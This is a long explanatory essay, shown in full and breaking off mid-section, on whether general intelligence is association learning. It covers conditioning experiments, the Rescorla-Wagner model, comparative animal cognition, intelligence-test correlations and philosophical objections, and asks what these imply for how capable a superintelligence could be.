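# Is general intelligence association learning, and what would that mean for how capable a superintelligence could be?

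## What does it mean to say that intelligence is association learning?

An association is a link between two mental items, or between a situation and an action, through which the first tends to bring on the second. For example, the word "salt" makes many English speakers think of pepper. Association learning, also called associative learning, is the forming and adjusting of such links through experience. Associationism is a family of theories in psychology and philosophy that explain learning, thinking or both by association. Some psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers hold that intelligence is fundamentally nothing more than association learning. Whether they are right bears on how far a machine could exceed human ability.

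John Locke gave the idea its name in 1700, and it dominated English-speaking theories of the mind from the early 18th century to the middle of the 20th, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*. Thomas Hobbes had given a famous example half a century before Locke. During a conversation about the English civil war, somebody asked what a Roman penny was worth. Hobbes thought the war had made the man think of the surrender of the king to his enemies, which suggested the betrayal of Christ, which suggested the thirty pence that paid for it. Each thought in that chain brings up the next because the two are already linked, not because one follows logically from the other. Most writers use "association" to mean this link rather than the train of thought.

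### How an association forms

The simplest account of how these links form is that things that occur together become linked, and each further pairing strengthens the link. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov produced such links experimentally in dogs. The smell of meat powder makes a dog salivate without any training. Pavlov presented the meat together with something that had no such effect, in the textbook version a bell, and after a number of pairings the bell alone made the dog salivate. Psychologists call this procedure classical conditioning. The meat is called the unconditioned stimulus because the dog's response to it is unlearned. The bell is called the conditioned stimulus once it triggers salivation by itself.

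Pavlov believed that any sight, sound, smell or touch could take the place of the bell. David Hume made much the same assumption about ideas in the 18th century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* points out. If association works the same way whatever is being associated, then a single process would be enough for both finding food and learning a language, with no special machinery for each. This is a large part of the theory's appeal as an account of general ability.

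In classical conditioning, the dog learns a new trigger for an old response, but it doesn't learn to do anything new. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, described experiments that went further. He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food in sight outside. Each box had a catch that some simple act would release. To open box A, a cat had to pull a wire loop at the front. A cat new to the box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach, and sooner or later caught the loop by accident. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. Cat number 12 took 160 seconds to escape from box A on its first trial, then 30, then 90, then 60. From the seventeenth trial on, it never took more than 10 seconds.

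The cats could learn an act that got them out without seeing any sense in the connection. Thorndike released some of them from another box whenever they happened to lick themselves, which had nothing to do with opening a door. They learned to lick soon after he put them in, although over time the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a motion or two of the tongue. In his account, the pleasure of getting out gradually "stamped in" the successful act, while the useless acts died away. Under what he called the law of effect, satisfaction that closely follows a response strengthens the link between the situation and that response, and discomfort weakens it. Psychologists now call this kind of learning operant conditioning. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that for Thorndike the reward was not part of the link, a point students often miss. For Thorndike, the cat came to feel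 like pulling the loop when it was in the box, but did not come to expect food.

Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a link, but he later gave most of it up. Hearst describes the best-known experiment behind this change, in which Thorndike asked blindfolded people to draw a four-inch line hundreds of times. When he told them nothing about the results, the lengths they had drawn most often at the start did not become more frequent, although the law of exercise predicted that they would. When he told them how long each line was, they improved. Repetition mattered mainly because it gave the law of effect more opportunities to operate.

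### Why pairing is not enough

Animal experiments in the late 1960s exposed a similar weakness in the idea that pairing alone builds associations. In the most instructive of these, described in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Leon Kamin (1967) trained rats to press a bar for food. Occasionally, a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. A rat that had linked the signal with the shock stopped pressing when the signal began. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether during the signal.

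Kamin gave one group of rats 16 trials in which a noise came before the shock, then 8 trials in which a light and the noise came on together before the shock. When he tested these rats with the light alone, their typical ratio was 0.45. Rats that had the same 8 trials of noise and light, but no earlier training with the noise, scored 0.05. Rats that had heard only the noise scored 0.44 when they first saw the light. The 8 pairings of light and shock had therefore taught the first group almost nothing. Kamin called this blocking, and he found that earlier training with the light also blocked learning about the noise.

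The rats had noticed the new signal, contrary to Kamin's first guess. On the trial when the light first joined the noise, before any shock could follow, the typical ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the light had disturbed them. When Kamin added the light and left out the shock, the rats used the light at once. By the second such trial their ratio was 0.31, while rats that heard the noise alone without a shock were still at 0.02. The rats could therefore learn about the light when it gave new information, but in the blocking experiment it was redundant because the noise already predicted the shock.

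Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this thought into a formula:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Pearce and Bouton (2001) explain the symbols in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*. V is the strength of the association between one cue, such as a light, and the outcome, such as a shock. ΔV is the change in that strength on a single trial. α and β are learning rates between 0 and 1. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the properties of the outcome. λ is the greatest total strength that the outcome can support, and it is higher for a bigger shock and 0 when no shock comes. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial, which represents how strongly the animal already expects the outcome. The term in brackets is therefore the gap between what happened and what the animal predicted. Learning in which each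 adjustment is proportional to that gap is called error-driven learning.

For example, the textbook chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* sets λ at 100 and the combined learning rate at 0.5. If a light is the only cue for the shock, each trial closes half the remaining gap to 100, so the light's strength rises from 0 to 50, 75, 87.5 and so on. The gains shrink because the shock is less surprising each time.

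Now suppose that the light has reached 100 and the experimenter adds a tone. The tone's own strength is 0, but ΣV, which counts both cues, is 100. The tone's gain is the learning rate times (100 − 100), which is nothing, however many trials follow. That is blocking. Suppose instead that light and tone are both new and equally noticeable, each with a learning rate of 0.2. On the first trial each gains 0.2 × 100 = 20, so together they stand at 40. On the second trial each gains 0.2 × 60 = 12, which brings them to 32 apiece. The next gain is 7.2. Learning stops when the sum reaches 100, and since the two cues have gained equally throughout, they end at 50 each. (These are strengths of links and not amounts of behaviour. Kamin's rats that met noise and light together from the start responded almost fully to the light alone.)

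This result depends on summing the strengths of all the cues present. Pearce and Bouton note that earlier theories used the gap between the maximum and the strength of the single cue, so the tone would have climbed towards 100 whether or not the light was already there. The sum also explains partial blocking. When Kamin cut the noise training short, the later signal acquired some strength, as the theory predicts, because a first cue at 60 leaves 40 for the two to share.

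Under this rule, an animal can even learn about an outcome that never arrives. If the light, again at 100, is presented with a new tone and no shock follows, λ is 0, the gap is −100, and at a rate of 0.2 the tone's strength falls to −20. The tone has become a sign of safety although it has never been paired with a shock. Pearce and Bouton report that animals do learn this way, and that a cue trained like this weakens their response to other cues that signal the shock.

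The rule does not explain everything about conditioning. If an experimenter repeatedly presents a tone with no consequence, animals are slower to learn about it afterwards. The formula cannot explain this, because when nothing is predicted and nothing happens, there is no gap between prediction and outcome, so nothing should change. Blocking may also have more than one cause. Pearce and Bouton think that shifts in attention probably contribute, though they find that most later theories have kept some form of error correction. Siegel and Allan (1996) add in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* that the formula is mathematically equivalent to the "delta rule", a standard method for training simple artificial neural networks.

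All this changes what "association learning" can reasonably mean. Even a rat learning to fear a light tracks its own prediction errors, which leads it to pick out the informative cues and ignore the rest. Half a century ago, specialists abandoned the theory that an animal just tallies which things occur together, so a critic who pictures association learning that way is attacking an outdated theory. Researchers have disputed whether a process driven by prediction errors should be called associative, but it still adjusts the strength of links through experience.

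### Claims about learning, thinking and amount

Conditioning experiments study how links form but leave open what a mind does with them afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things that a theorist may call associative. Associative learning is the process described so far. Associative structure is the stored link itself. A person who links "green" with "toucan" need not believe that any toucan is green. The link only makes the thought of one bring up the thought of the other, whereas a belief attributes greenness to a bird. An associative transition is a step in thought that happens because of a link, like the steps in Hobbes's example. In an inference, by contrast, the thinker reaches the conclusion because of the form of the premises: if it is an F, then it is a G; it is an F; so it is a G. Associative implementation is the underlying machinery, typically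 a network of simple units in a brain or computer, with connections of varying strength.

A mind can be associative in one of these respects and not in another. Many people who think that reasoning is computation over sentence-like symbols also think that the brain is an associative network that runs this computation. Associative learning can also produce propositions as well as mere links. In the encyclopedia's example, a child whose father always makes dinner as soon as he comes home may learn either a mere link between father and dinner or the proposition that if the father is home, dinner will come soon.

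The statement that intelligence is association learning covers several claims. The claim about learning is that the basic process by which minds learn is associative. The claim about thinking, which is stronger, is that thought itself is nothing but one association leading to another. The claim about amount is that greater intelligence is more, faster or finer association, not a different process.

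Someone can accept the claim about learning and reject the other two. The child in the example may have learned the rule about dinner through repeated pairings and error correction, and then used it to draw a real inference. Someone who believes this can also think that people surpass other animals because of inference or language, rather than because they have more associations.

One can also claim that thinking is associative without claiming that learning is. A mind could get all its links from heredity or from an engineer, and think only by following them. Its thinking would be entirely associative, though it had learned nothing by association. One such mind might be more intelligent than another because it could hold more in mind at once, and not because it had more or better links. No prominent thinker seems to have held quite this position, but the Scottish philosopher Thomas Brown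 came some way towards it in the early 19th century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reduced all the mind's supposed faculties to one feeling following another, but accepted some inborn beliefs, including each person's belief that they remain the same person over time.

The claim about amount is compatible with a mind that does much more than associate. Even if everyone were equally good at logical reasoning and testing hypotheses, the difference between a quick person and a slow one could still lie in the stock of associations they have to reason with and how fast those associations come to mind.

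The early associationists disagreed mostly over the claim about thinking. Locke, who named association, treated it as a failure of reason and the root of madness. Hume applied it to trains of thought in general, and David Hartley set out to derive memory, imagination and the rest of psychology from it. Thorndike sought the origin of human judgement and inference in the associations of animals, and asserted that his two laws account for all learning, including imitation and reasoning. His puzzle-box experiments don't support so broad a claim. They are good evidence that cats learn some things by association, as Kamin's results are for rats, but they provide little evidence about how a person proves a theorem or why one person does it better than another. The claim about amount matters most for how capable a machine could become, and it is the one these experiments were least designed to test.

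### General intelligence and superintelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains. A program that only plays chess lacks it, however well it plays. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans across virtually all domains of human interest.

Neither definition sets a precise threshold, so researchers who need one have to say which humans they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, informally defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In the report's example, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years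 on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would be perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in only one domain.

Genewein and colleagues can leave the thresholds rough because they treat intelligence as a continuum. They take the idea from a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's authors. The measure scores an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on simpler tasks. Because only performance counts, an agent that got its score by association would be as intelligent as one that got the same score by logical deduction. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether an association learner could become superintelligent.

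People who accept the associative view draw opposite conclusions from it. Some conclude that if greater intelligence is only more and better association, a machine can be far more intelligent than any human. Others conclude that an association learner depends on its experience, which limits how capable it can become.

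## Do differences in intelligence come down to association learning?

The argument that a machine could surpass people just by associating more and better depends on the claim about amount. If that claim is true, more intelligent species should form associations better than less intelligent ones, and people who score high on intelligence tests should form them better than people who score low. Psychologists have looked for both patterns.

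### Thorndike's quantitative theory

Thorndike made the claim openly in the last chapter of *Animal Intelligence*. He had tested fish, chicks, cats, dogs and monkeys, and thought they all learned in the same basic way. One of his monkeys took 36 minutes to pull out the nail that held a box shut and reach the banana inside, then 2 minutes and 20 seconds on the second trial. The species differed in how many associations they could form, how quickly they formed them, how long the associations lasted, and how complex and delicate they were. A fish had great trouble learning to leave a pen through a hole in a screen. A monkey quickly learned to climb down when it saw one letter on a card and to stay still when it saw another, and it did nearly as well 50 days later.

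Thorndike put humans at the far end of this progression. He suggested that reasoning, which seems to separate people sharply from other animals, might result from a huge increase in the number and delicacy of human associations.

Thorndike's explanation of how this could happen starts from the idea that animals feel a situation as one vague whole. He had taught a kitten to react differently to "I must feed those cats" and "I will not feed them", but he thought it took in each signal as a single lump of sound, tone and head movement, without separating the words. People can break situations into parts, he thought, because they gradually learn to think of anything that turns up in many different combinations separately from those combinations. A child who sees six lines, six dots and six peas ends up with an idea of six. A baby grabs its bottle, sucks it, drops it and turns it over, and because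 the sight of the bottle becomes linked to so many acts, it eventually becomes an idea separate from each of them. On this account, a finer brain with more connections will produce more ideas of this sort. Once children have a stock of ideas, they start to compare them and draw conclusions, often bad ones, like that of a three-year-old Thorndike quoted, who had planted ten cents and expected to be rich.

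This is an ingenious account of how reasoning might grow out of association, but Thorndike had little evidence that it does. His best argument was that a baby of six months to a year differs from a monkey only in the quantity and quality of its associations, yet grows up to reason. An inborn capacity for reasoning that matures after the first year would also explain this. Thorndike dismissed such a capacity as a mystery that nobody could demonstrate, which is fair, but doesn't show that his own explanation is right. He had also taken a different view in his 1898 dissertation, reprinted in the same book, where he wrote that the cognitive side of the mind had changed "not only in quantity but also in quality".

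Thorndike later applied the idea to differences between people. Woodworth (1952), in *Edward Lee Thorndike*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, calls this Thorndike's "quantitative theory". According to the theory, the only general mental ability is the ability to learn connections, and people of higher ability have more connections and subtler ones.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

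Thorndike's progression requires some animal species to associate better than others. Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed the experiments on vertebrates in 1982 and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) therefore recommended the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree.

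Macphail thought that most apparent differences came from "contextual variables". When a rat solves a problem and a fish fails it, the fish may be less intelligent, but it may also be less hungry, see the signals poorly or find the response awkward. An experimenter can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry, but can repeat the test at many levels of hunger, with other rewards and other responses, and conclude that the fish is less intelligent only if it keeps failing. This takes a lot of time, and few researchers had done it.

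Goldfish can learn to link one stimulus with another, although an early comparison with rats suggested they couldn't. In a 1942 experiment, rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets until the experimenter suddenly cut the reward to 16. The rats became slower than rats that had never received more than 16. When other researchers cut the reward of goldfish from 40 worms to 4, the fish didn't slow down at all. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish do not, because fish can link a stimulus only with a response. This would have been a difference in kind, but Bitterman himself later showed that goldfish do link stimuli with each other. The effect of cutting the reward also turned out to be unreliable in rats, which don't show it in an alley when the reward changes from strong to weak sugar water.

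In a similar case, one team found that pigeons did worse than rats in a maze with several arms, where the animal has to remember where it has already eaten. A second team made small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the first team's rats.

If all these animals are equally intelligent, their intelligence may be something simple. Macphail suggested that association is at its core. Causes precede effects in every habitat, so a mechanism that detects which events go together would be useful to any animal. He thought association could even explain behaviour that seems to follow a rule, if an animal can link a reward with an abstract cue such as "the object that was rewarded last time".

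Macphail made an exception only for humans. He thought it more likely that language makes people more intelligent than other animals than that greater intelligence gave them language. Researchers had taught apes large vocabularies of signs, but he thought that plain associations between signs and things could account for this, and no ape had convincingly mastered sentences. He concluded that people have the same basic intelligence as other vertebrates plus an inborn device for acquiring language, which helps them with problems of every kind. Macphail agreed with Thorndike that animals rely mainly on association, but he denied that having more of it makes one species more intelligent than another.

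Most of the specialists who commented on Macphail's article rejected his null hypothesis. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that two of them called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Later experiments gave critics more evidence. *Arthropod Intelligence*, an article on hunting spiders, mentions a task in which animals sort pictures into categories. Monkeys and other primates learn faster when they can sort the pictures by attending to a single visible feature, but pigeons do not. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence, and that some intelligent behaviour in animals depends on more than association.

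*Macphail (1987) Revisited* is more favorable to his hypothesis. It finds that many supposed differences in kind look more like differences in degree once researchers allow for perception, motor skills and motivation. It also concedes that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because nobody can be sure that a test suits the species taking it. This is a serious weakness, since a defender of Macphail can explain away any species' failure on a test, and the lack of a demonstrated difference doesn't establish that there is none. Still, his criticism damages Thorndike's theory too. If a small change to a maze can raise a pigeon's performance to the level of a rat's, the old experiments can't establish a scale of associative power from fish to monkeys.

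### Chained associations and memory for sequences

Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind also believe that association explains most of what animals do, but think people differ from animals mainly in memory. They set out the theory in a 2023 book, *The Human Evolutionary Transition*. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) summarises its main arguments.

The theory has to explain how animals learn long series of actions. Gulls, for example, learn to find bags of crisps, carry them off and tear them open, though they have no inborn interest in the bags. In the models that Lind and Jon-And describe, the animal separately remembers how well each action works in each situation and how valuable each situation is. Once a gull has eaten crisps from a bag, the sight of a bag becomes valuable in itself. Seeing a bag can then reinforce whatever the gull did just before,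 and earlier steps are learned in the same way, working backwards. Psychologists call this chaining. The gull doesn't need to remember the whole series, because each step produces the cue for the next.

Chaining can be slow, because the animal must first find something that works by chance. An animal with m possible actions can perform mˡ different series of l actions. With 10 actions, there are 1,000 possible series of three and 10 billion possible series of ten. Wild chimpanzees need nearly four years to learn to combine the five basic actions for cracking a nut with a stone. The possibilities also multiply in perception. An animal that can recognise n stimuli and responds only to the present one has n situations to learn about. If it also keeps track of the order of the last two, it has up to n². Most animals may therefore do better to ignore order.

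Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, tested whether animals ignore it. They collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell sequences apart. In one, pigeons got food for responding after coloured light A followed by coloured light B, but not after BA, AA or BB. The pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% correct. When Ghirlanda and colleagues gave people the same task, the people passed 95% within 25 trials per sequence. Across all the experiments, the animal species did not differ reliably in how fast they learned, which is what Macphail would have predicted.

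The animals could see and hear the stimuli. Rats need 10 to 50 trials to tell two single stimuli apart, but they can need thousands for two sequences. In another experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but barely improved at distinguishing BAB from AAB in about 2,000 trials.

Ghirlanda and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model. Each stimulus leaves a trace in memory whose strength, m, lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the following rate:

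- while the stimulus is present: r₁(1 − m)
- while it is absent: −r₂m

Here r₁ and r₂ are constants that say how fast traces build up and fade. The animal stores only the strengths of the traces and has no record of their order. Suppose, for illustration, that a trace closes 60% of the gap to 1 while its stimulus is on and loses 60% of its strength while another stimulus is on. After AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.6 and fallen back to 0.24, while the trace of B is at 0.6. The other sequences end as follows:

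| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| BA | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| AA | 0.84 | 0 | 0.85 |

The model predicts that the closer two sequences are, the harder they are to tell apart. An animal that has learned to respond to AB should therefore confuse it most with BB and least with AA, and experimenters found this order in dogs and pigeons. Someone who remembers "A first, then B" should find AA, BA and BB about equally easy to reject, and the people in the replication learned them at similar speeds. Across 68 sets of animal data, the model's predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. This is impressive, although Ghirlanda and colleagues fitted the rates separately for each experiment, which makes a close match easier.

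### Disputes over the human advantage

The 2017 comparison included no great apes. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) tested one great ape species, bonobos, which failed to distinguish the sequence blue–yellow from the other three sequences after more than 2,000 trials. Five people who took the test averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

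Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that such tasks are unfair to animals. Nothing about blue followed by yellow explains why one button should be right and another wrong. People readily guess that order matters because they have spent their lives with spoken words, recipes and tunes, but an ape has no reason to guess it. In the researchers' own task, the order of events had a physical consequence that an ape could understand. The experimenter dropped a ball of paper towel and a treat into an upright tube. If the ball went in first, it blocked the tube and kept the treat from falling into a box, but if the treat went in first, it was lost.

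The animals still did badly, with no monkey getting past the training and no chimpanzee meeting the standard within the planned 300 trials, although one did after 324. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that their theory predicts these failures. They have a point about the chimpanzees, because a single late success is weak evidence against the theory, especially as neither of the two chimpanzees tested without the causal set-up finished the test. The results from children are harder for them to dismiss. When the task had no causal logic, children found it difficult until they were 10 or 11. If humans are born with an accurate memory for order, a child of seven should not struggle with two items. But Reindl and colleagues acknowledge that their task also demanded a lot of self-control and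 working memory, which young children lack, so the difficulty may not have been with order.

Budgerigars may also be an exception. In an earlier experiment, they learned to tell sound patterns like ABA from patterns like AAB, and five of the six birds then sorted patterns made entirely of new sounds, which fading traces of the old sounds can't easily explain. In *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, Watanabe and Tsuji (2026) repeated the test with pictures. Two of their four budgerigars failed the basic training despite more than 10,000 trials, and the only bird that completed every stage showed no sign of recognising the pattern in new pictures. Eight of ten students learned the task in an average of 28.5 trials and applied it perfectly to new pictures. Budgerigars learn new calls all their lives, so they may have a specialised ability for sound. Watanabe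 and Tsuji also point out that Ghirlanda and colleagues never tested the trace model against explicit rivals, such as the theory that animals learn a rule.

Accurate memory for order would help with many things that people do better than other animals, such as language, where a killer whale is different from a whale killer, and arithmetic, where 3 − 5 is different from 5 − 3. If the theory is right, human learning may still be associative, but it uses much better memories of events. An animal would not catch up by forming more associations between the same fading traces. Associations that rely on a memory that separates AB from BA could be called more "delicate", in Thorndike's word. But if that word covers a new way of storing events, it could cover almost any improvement to a mind, and the claim about amount would mean little.

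### Culture and shared learning processes

The late success of the children in Reindl and colleagues' task fits a different theory, in which culture supplies much of what seems to be inborn. The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends this theory in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. She starts with reading, which humans have not had time to evolve a special capacity for, because writing is only about five thousand years old. Yet after years of teaching, people read as quickly and automatically as if they had been born able to. Heyes argues that imitation, the understanding of other people's thoughts and even language develop in much the same way.

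Heyes thinks that babies learn to imitate by association, with help from other people. To copy a smile, a baby has to connect the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one, although it can't see its own face. Adults constantly copy babies' expressions, so the baby sees a smile while it feels itself smile. Mirrors and games in which everybody makes the same movement also let a baby see a movement while making it. Ordinary association learning can then form the link, without any inborn machinery for imitation. Once children can imitate, they can learn many other things from the people around them.

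Heyes thinks humans inherit a friendlier temperament than chimpanzees do, a stronger tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general processes of learning and memory. Because of this last difference, the claim about amount is partly right. But the extra power accounts for human thinking only in combination with skills that earlier generations developed and passed on. A person who grew up without those skills would have the same power but be far less capable.

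Language is the hardest case for this theory. Macphail relied on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that no general learning process could work out the rules of grammar from what children hear. If Chomsky is right, at least one important part of human intelligence comes from neither more association learning nor cultural invention. The competing explanations also overlap. Ghirlanda and colleagues think language and memory for order may help each other develop. If so, no single factor would explain the gap between humans and other animals.

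### Association learning and intelligence test scores

Comparing people avoids some of these difficulties, because everyone can take the same test with the same instructions. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. He called the factor that all the tests share *g*, for general intelligence. As a statistical pattern, *g* is among the most reliable findings in psychology, according to Kaufman (2011), but its cause is still unsettled. One possible cause, according to the claim about amount, is that some people are better at forming associations, which helps them with everything.

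Several studies from the 1930s to the 1970s found little or no relation between association learning and general ability. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences between people, so Williams and Pearlberg (2006) compared an easy task with a hard one. In the easy task, people study 30 pairs of words, then see the first word of each pair and type the second. In the hard task, they study ten words, each of which leads to three others depending on which key they press. With LAB on the screen, for example, pressing A brings up PUN, B brings up TRY and C brings up EGG. Both tasks have 30 answers, but in the hard one each answer depends on both the word and the key. Scores on the hard task correlated with scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, but scores on the easy task did not reliably do so.

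In the most informative follow-up, *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* (2009), Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues gave both tasks to 169 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. To estimate *g*, they combined Raven's matrices with tests of verbal reasoning and of rotating shapes in the mind. They also measured processing speed, which is how fast people can do simple things such as crossing out the highest number in a row. To measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, they had the students remember words while checking sums.

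A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Scores on Raven's matrices correlated modestly with both learning tasks, at 0.32 for the hard one and 0.31 for the easy one, so this time the easy task was related to intelligence too. Kaufman and colleagues then used a statistical method that estimates what several tests have in common and removes the random error in each. With this method, association learning correlated 0.45 with *g*, compared with 0.48 for working memory and 0.38 for processing speed.

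The correlation between association learning and *g* apparently did not come from working memory alone, though people with good working memories might be better at memorising words. Association learning correlated only 0.22 with working memory, and it still helped to predict *g* when Kaufman and colleagues took working memory and speed into account. In an earlier study, Tamez, Myerson and Hale (2008) found that working memory no longer predicted scores on Raven's matrices once they allowed for performance on the hard learning task. In *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, the same researchers studied adults aged 30 to 80, and their data fitted a model in which working memory affects reasoning through association learning.

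These results give the claim about amount some support, but not enough. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and 0.45 squared is about 0.2, so about four-fifths of the variation in *g* was not shared with association learning. Adding working memory and speed still left 60% unexplained. Kaufman and colleagues used only one test of working memory. A fuller measurement might have reduced association learning's apparent contribution, though better measurement of association learning might equally have increased it.

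The tasks also probably did not measure what Thorndike had in mind. The students were deliberately memorising words, and Kaufman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to implicit learning, in which people pick up links through exposure without noticing. Much of what Thorndike described in cats and monkeys looks more like implicit learning than like studying a word list. A test of how fast people memorise new pairs also leaves out most of Thorndike's theory, which included how many associations a person already has, how long they last and how fine they are.

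### Why test scores correlate, and what this can prove

Spearman thought that test scores correlate because every test draws on a single general power. Thorndike disagreed, and their dispute lasted for decades. In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can arise without one. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he later called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

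Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and that each person has a random half of them. A person's score on a test is the number of bonds they have among those that the test samples. If two tests each sample 400 bonds at random, the second will typically include 40% of the bonds in the first, so they will share 160. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the number in each test, which is 160/400 = 0.4. More generally, if one test samples a proportion p of all the bonds and another samples a proportion q, the expected correlation is approximately

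r = √(pq)

This correlation is always positive, even though having one bond doesn't make a person more likely to have another. The formula is also the product of one number for each test, √p and √q. Spearman had treated this pattern as the distinguishing sign of a single general power.

In Thomson's model, √p is also the correlation between a test and the total number of bonds a person has. The *g* that a statistician extracts from the scores would then be an estimate of that total. This fits the claim about amount very well, if bonds are associations. But Thomson's mathematics works equally well if bonds are brain cells, pieces of knowledge or reasoning skills, so it doesn't show that they are associations. It shows that differences in the number of small things people have could produce *g*, and that the existence of *g* doesn't settle whether they do.

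A third explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary understands more explanations and so learns to reason better, which helps the child learn new words. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that association learning and reasoning strengthen each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them with five statistical models (*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, 2026). Only the model that Ren and colleagues had used suggested that better association learning leads to later gains in reasoning. Two others suggested that it leads to losses, a fourth showed no effect, and the fifth fitted the data well without including any influence of one ability on the other.

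Intelligence could also improve association learning, which is the reverse of what the claim about amount requires. Someone who has to remember that LAB and B go with TRY might invent a story about a scientist who tries something twice. Inventing it takes reasoning and knowledge, so intelligent people may learn word lists faster because they are better at finding such tricks. *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* analyses its data in this direction and finds that people who reason well about new problems learn more new words. A third factor, such as the ability to concentrate through a long, boring session, might also improve both scores.

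Even if we knew what causes differences in intelligence between people, that would not show how any one of them thinks. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) stress that *g* describes how a population varies, while a mental process happens within one person. Every car in a race needs an engine, but if the engines are identical, differences in speed must come from something else, such as the tyres. Similarly, association learning could be essential to all thinking, but if everyone were equally good at it, it would be unrelated to differences in test scores.

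## What do critics say association cannot explain?

Since the 18th century, critics have denied that all thinking and learning is association. Some argue that one idea leading to another does not amount to a thought. Others point to animals that learned things an associative theory predicts they wouldn't, or failed to learn things it predicts they would.

### Links and judgements

Critics say association cannot explain predication, which means attributing a property to a thing. The idea of flying may always follow the idea of birds in someone's mind, but unlike the thought that birds fly, that sequence can't be true or false. A stronger link doesn't change this, because it only brings up the second idea more reliably. "Birds don't fly" brings up the same two ideas, although it is the opposite judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant gave the first major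 discussion of this problem in 1781, and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor restated it in 2003.

Some experimental evidence supports the critics. Many social psychologists have treated people's automatic likes and dislikes as links between a person or group and a good or bad feeling. If they are right, these attitudes should change in response to new pairings but not to reasons. In one experiment, however, people read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it, then learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire. Their automatic reaction to him immediately turned positive. In other experiments, reading a statement about how good or bad something was changed automatic attitudes more than repeated pairings did. Some links resist reasons. For example, a diner who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell after learning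 that somebody had poisoned that plate. But the experiments show that at least some of what looked like association in people depends on what they believe.

Robert Rescorla, who helped devise the error-correction formula, replied that the items an animal links can themselves have structure. In his experiments, animals seemed to represent a compound signal as a whole and then link that representation with an outcome. This is a reasonable defence of association learning, but it concedes the critics' main point. If the thought that birds fly is a structured item, then its structure makes it a thought, whatever its links with other thoughts.

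### Systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known version of this objection. Their target was connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a pattern they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. If a thought is only a set of linked ideas, the two sets have the same members, so it is hard to explain even how the thoughts differ.

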